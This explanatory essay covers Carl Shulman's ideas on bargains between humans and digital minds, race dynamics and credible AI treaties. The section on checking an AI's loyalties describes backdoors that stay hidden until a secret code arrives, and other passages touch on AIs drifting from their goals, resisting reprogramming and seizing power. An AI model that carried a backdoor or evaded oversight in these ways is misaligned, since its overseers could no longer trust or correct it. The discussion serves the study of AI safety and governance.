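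Davis thinks the language of rights and consent is too human. Humans evolved to resent being controlled, but an AI's training determines what it wants and what hurts it. In Davis's example, a political campaign trains AIs to argue for its candidate online, and they carry on after the candidate has lost. Silencing them might feel to them like being unable to breathe, yet most people would want them to stop. A right to free speech would not solve this, because the problem is the goal the campaign gave them. A co-author of *Propositions* replied that it was the outline of an abandoned book, and that reasoning from first principles might be just as unreliable as comparing AIs with humans. Davis's example is still a good reason to regulate how people design minds, instead of relying on rights granted later.

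Shulman and Bostrom's own compromise may depend on manufactured consent, because one way they suggest to protect humans is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They point out that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes to chance. They think a mild wish to respect humans need not cause a mind inner conflict or interfere with the rest of its life. But the fact that programmers must choose does not show that they may choose in humanity's favour. This would be better than programming a mind to obey a company only if the digital minds had good lives and plenty of freedom to pursue their own aims.

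### Whether a human share is favouritism

Shulman says that humans need "some degree of stable favouritism" to survive, because the resources that support one person could support many digital minds. He and Bostrom ask whether such favouritism would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if they are made of different materials. Mathers points out that this principle protects digital minds less than it seems to, because someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept it and still deny that digital minds have any rights.

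Most defences of favouring humans over digital minds are weak. Very different minds may need different treatment, but this does not justify giving less to a digital mind that closely resembles a human or has greater needs. An AI that works with us may be more a part of our community than a stranger on the other side of the world, so the fact that states favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners does not clearly justify favouring humans over AIs. Demanding a large share for humans because they have more power comes close to saying that might makes right, and this argument would no longer help humans if digital minds became more powerful.

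Shulman and Bostrom's better defence is that people already think it right to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. Humans could be such a minority among digital minds. This would justify giving people enough to live well, but probably not giving each person half of humanity's current power supply. The case for a larger share has to rest on the bargain, which takes almost nothing from the other side and protects both sides if their moral views are mistaken.

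Giving AIs all the power would not ensure that digital minds had good lives either. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an AI that seized power could create whatever minds were useful to it, including asteroid-mining robots that suffered whenever they missed a speck of dust. He wants many different values to influence which minds humans and AIs create.

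## How rivals could make agreements they can trust

A party that expects to become much stronger can promise now to share and break the promise later. This is the commitment problem, and it threatens every bargain Shulman hopes for. A country with even odds of winning everything may sincerely agree to take half. If its odds later rise to 99 per cent, half will look like a bad deal, and others may be unable to enforce the agreement. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to race, even though both would gain by sharing. They need a *credible agreement*, which each side has good reason to expect the other to keep even after power shifts.

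Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that countries should make their commitments before anyone has a decisive lead. His example is the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. American export controls depend heavily on Dutch cooperation. But American companies build the leading AI models under American law, so the Dutch could help create a technology that later leaves them at another country's mercy.

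Shulman thinks the Dutch should ask for assurances now, perhaps in a treaty. The United States would promise not to seize unclaimed resources in the oceans and space, even if it had a large lead in AI. It would also promise not to use AI to interfere in other countries' elections, and to give its partners a fair share of the benefits. The Dutch would need to check that the United States was keeping these promises, so Shulman wants them to develop enough AI expertise to test American models and to have their own staff in American data centres.

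Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from swapping in a different model, or dropping the deal once it had a decisive advantage. The Dutch can threaten to withhold their machines today, but that threat would no longer work once American robots could build the same machines. They have to use their influence before then to get protections that will last after it is gone.

### What a race does to safety

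*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing, with no agreement between them, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

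Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. At full enmity, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because if it took more care, its rival could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety level to about 0.3, for a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives the rival a 60 per cent chance of a success worth 0.5, which is just as good. A believable promise to share the gains would have the same effect,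 because it would make losing the race less bad.

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, face a different choice. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses total safety.

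The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. A team that finds out it is weak has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader that finds a rival close behind skips some precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, as in the second row, it is safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has less need to cut corners.

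The model is too simple for anyone to take the zeros literally. Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now publish test scores for each new model are much less ignorant.

Shulman wants rivals to see whether others are keeping a deal. The teams in the model have no deal to keep and learn only how strong their rivals are, so the result need not conflict with his call for transparency. The 2013 paper recommends joint projects and agreements as ways out of the race, and it warns that secrecy can make them harder to reach.

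In practice, though, an inspector who reads a rival's code to check its loyalties also learns how capable it is. If the deal then collapsed, both sides would resume racing with a much better idea of how close the race was. Inspections should therefore reveal as little as possible about capability, and they should start only once both sides have accepted limits that would be hard to abandon.

### How much delay is worth

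Shulman told Patel in 2023 that spending one to three years on the intelligence explosion, instead of a few months, would be a clear win if going more slowly could avert a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Rough arithmetic supports this. About 60 million people die each year, so even if faster AI could have prevented every death, a three-year delay would lead to about 180 million deaths. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 10 per cent risk to 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. On these figures, a three-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 2 percentage points.

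Governments might still fail to agree because they don't recognise a real danger in time. Climate scientists needed decades to reach a firm consensus, and governments have still done less than they should. Shulman therefore wants experiments that show clearly how dangerous AI systems are. Strong evidence of danger would make each government more cautious and give it reason to expect caution from its rivals.

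Progress on safety could weaken the agreement. Shulman warned that once the risk seemed to be down to 1 or 0.1 per cent, people might round it to zero and start racing again. But a longer transition would give rivals time to build trust in stages, with each side cooperating as long as it could see the other doing the same.

A slowdown would have to include all the great powers. One country can ban genetically modified crops whatever its neighbours do, but a country that slowed down AI alone might fall behind militarily. In 2024 Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best outcome might be an international deal to control the pace of progress around the time AI can fully automate AI research. The next best would be a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. The worst might be a close race between companies. If only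 the most worried companies paused, the least worried would gain influence.

### Checking an AI's loyalties

Several countries might agree to rely on the same AI, or let one country's AI run things they all depend on. Each country would need to know whose side the AI would take in a civil war, or if the head of the company that made it defied the government. Ordinary testing may not show this, because a crisis is hard to stage convincingly and someone could have trained the AI with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it receives a secret code.

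Shulman thinks current methods could not reliably find a hidden backdoor. If Microsoft hid backdoors in Windows, he says, other countries' experts would probably miss some of them. Intelligence agencies find many previously unknown flaws in software, but they do not all find the same ones, so each must be missing some.

Shulman suggests inspecting an AI model's code and training data instead of the finished model. Experts from several countries could write the code together and check the data before anyone trained on it. Wiblin proposes that each side could then retrain the model from the same data and see whether it got the same result. Shulman thinks this is too optimistic. People have slipped flaws into open-source software that anyone can read, and even a record of every change and every team meeting might not expose them. A detailed record would still help, because anyone cheating would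 have more chances to make a mistake.

If joint construction also failed, the countries could share a short, clear recipe for training an AI, and each could train its own copy, so none would have to trust a model that another country had built. But each would have an AI that could help it make weapons of mass destruction, and they would have to trust one another not to use it that way. Shulman expects this to be harder to manage than a single AI that they can verify will follow rules they have all agreed on.

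That AI would obey the treaty instead of any one member. It would be as capable as a person, so it could report a member that tried to steal or reprogram it. Shulman adds that it would have to resist such attempts, because an AI that refuses to overthrow a democracy offers little protection if someone can illegally reprogram it to obey.

The AI would also need rules for whose orders to follow. In some Latin American crises, the president and congress have each claimed to be in the right, judges have been divided, and the army has ended up choosing a side. Robot soldiers would face the same choice, so governments would have to decide in advance how to settle such disputes.

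Within a democracy, Shulman wants a large supermajority, including opposition parties, to approve the motives of powerful AI systems and any changes to those motives. The US Federal Election Commission already has members from both main parties, because voters would not trust a referee from only one. He also suggests passing detailed laws in advance, letting supreme courts hear disputes immediately, and holding elections more often when technology is changing very fast. Wiblin pointed out that more frequent US elections would probably require a constitutional amendment. Shulman conceded that such reforms would need a lot of foresight and meet "great inertia and resistance".

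Supermajority rules would stop a party that wins one election from programming the army to keep it in power. But they would also let a minority stop others from fixing a bad rule.

### Advisers that both sides can believe

Rivals might also use AI advisers to predict how a treaty would work or to judge another government's intentions. Each would suspect the other's adviser of bias. Shulman suggests that each side train its own model to make accurate predictions and examine its internal workings to find out what it treats as true. If the separately built models gave the same answer, both sides would have reason to believe it. He compares this to scientists of different religions who agree about when the dinosaurs lived.

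Most voters could not check a model themselves, even if they could see all its code, so they would have to rely on experts they trusted. Shulman therefore wants different political factions to help build and audit the models. In 2024 he suggested that American conservatives might more readily believe an unwelcome answer from Elon Musk's Grok than from another company's chatbot.

Once AI technology is mature, any country could train a good adviser from textbook knowledge. Early on, though, the leading country may refuse to hand over its model, because the model gives it much of its bargaining power. A country that is behind may also be unable to judge the leader's AI. Shulman calls these "the really hard cases".

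They are also the cases where an agreement matters most, so his methods may not be ready when rivals first need them. Early agreements would have to depend more on things inspectors can count or visit, such as chips and data centres. Shulman mentions tracking computing power as one way to help check that countries keep their promises.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Shulman and his co-authors Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel suggest a more radical solution in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. A country that later became more powerful than the others could not abandon the compromise, because the AI systems would still be stronger than it was and would not take its orders.

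The three authors argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Institutions today often fail because leaders die, soldiers change sides or foreign armies invade. Written rules also leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a new technology. An AI institution could store entire minds that understood its purpose, and start a fresh copy of one to rule on each difficult case.

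Computers can keep such records almost free of errors by storing several copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. Keeping copies all over the world would protect the records from local disasters.

Even an AI with perfect records could change its goals as it learned. The institution could guard against this by testing its AI systems in simulated crises, having other AIs supervise them, and often resetting them to an earlier version. If the institution was already dominant, it could also afford to watch everyone who might threaten it. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, and the authors expect that price to fall a lot.

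They are confident about storing information and defending an already dominant institution, but less sure that anyone could prevent AI systems' goals from drifting. They claim that such institutions are possible, not that people will probably build them. The claim also depends on people learning how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### The risk of enforcing the wrong thing

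The same methods could keep a dictatorship in power just as well as they could enforce a fair bargain. They could also preserve a mistake. For example, a society might give digital minds too few protections and make its rules permanent before it realised the error. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution that feared change could ban philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress, so that even an incoherent set of values might never face a challenge.

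Shulman replies that avoiding stable institutions would not keep the future open, because a society that doesn't make permanent dictatorship impossible will probably fall into one eventually.

He told Patel in 2023 that fast AI would make this urgent. If minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans fought a devastating war once every thousand years of their own time, humans would see one every year. People who usually ignore distant dangers would then have a strong reason to support a permanent ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction.

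A society could make a few such rules permanent and leave everything else open. Shulman and his co-authors consider institutions that would resist all change except the kinds people had approved in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such institutions would protect well against dictatorship but less well against mistakes, because the founders could be wrong about which kinds of change to allow. An AI ordered to preserve democracy might have to decide whether giving billions of digital minds the vote would fulfil or violate those orders.

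Founders could reduce the risk by building an institution to last a few decades and extending it as they became more confident. But an end date brings back the commitment problem, since a country that expects to be dominant when the agreement expires can wait until then. A longer guarantee gives rivals more to rely on but does more harm if its terms are wrong.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

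The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they are far from an agreement of this kind. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

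Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

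Without detailed terms and some means of inspection, neither country could show that the other had broken the agreement. The rule would also do little to prevent a seizure of power, because the human involved could be a dictator giving orders to a robot army. Shulman's proposals focus instead on which orders the robots would refuse.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he saw the case for keeping military decisions under human control. But he said that if there were thousands of robots for every person, relying on armed forces that did not depend on AI would be close to disarming. To enforce such a limit, countries would need a way to stop anyone who broke it.

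The talks are at least happening while both countries still have something to bargain with. If the new channel works, each country could see whether the other keeps small promises before it has to rely on a large one.
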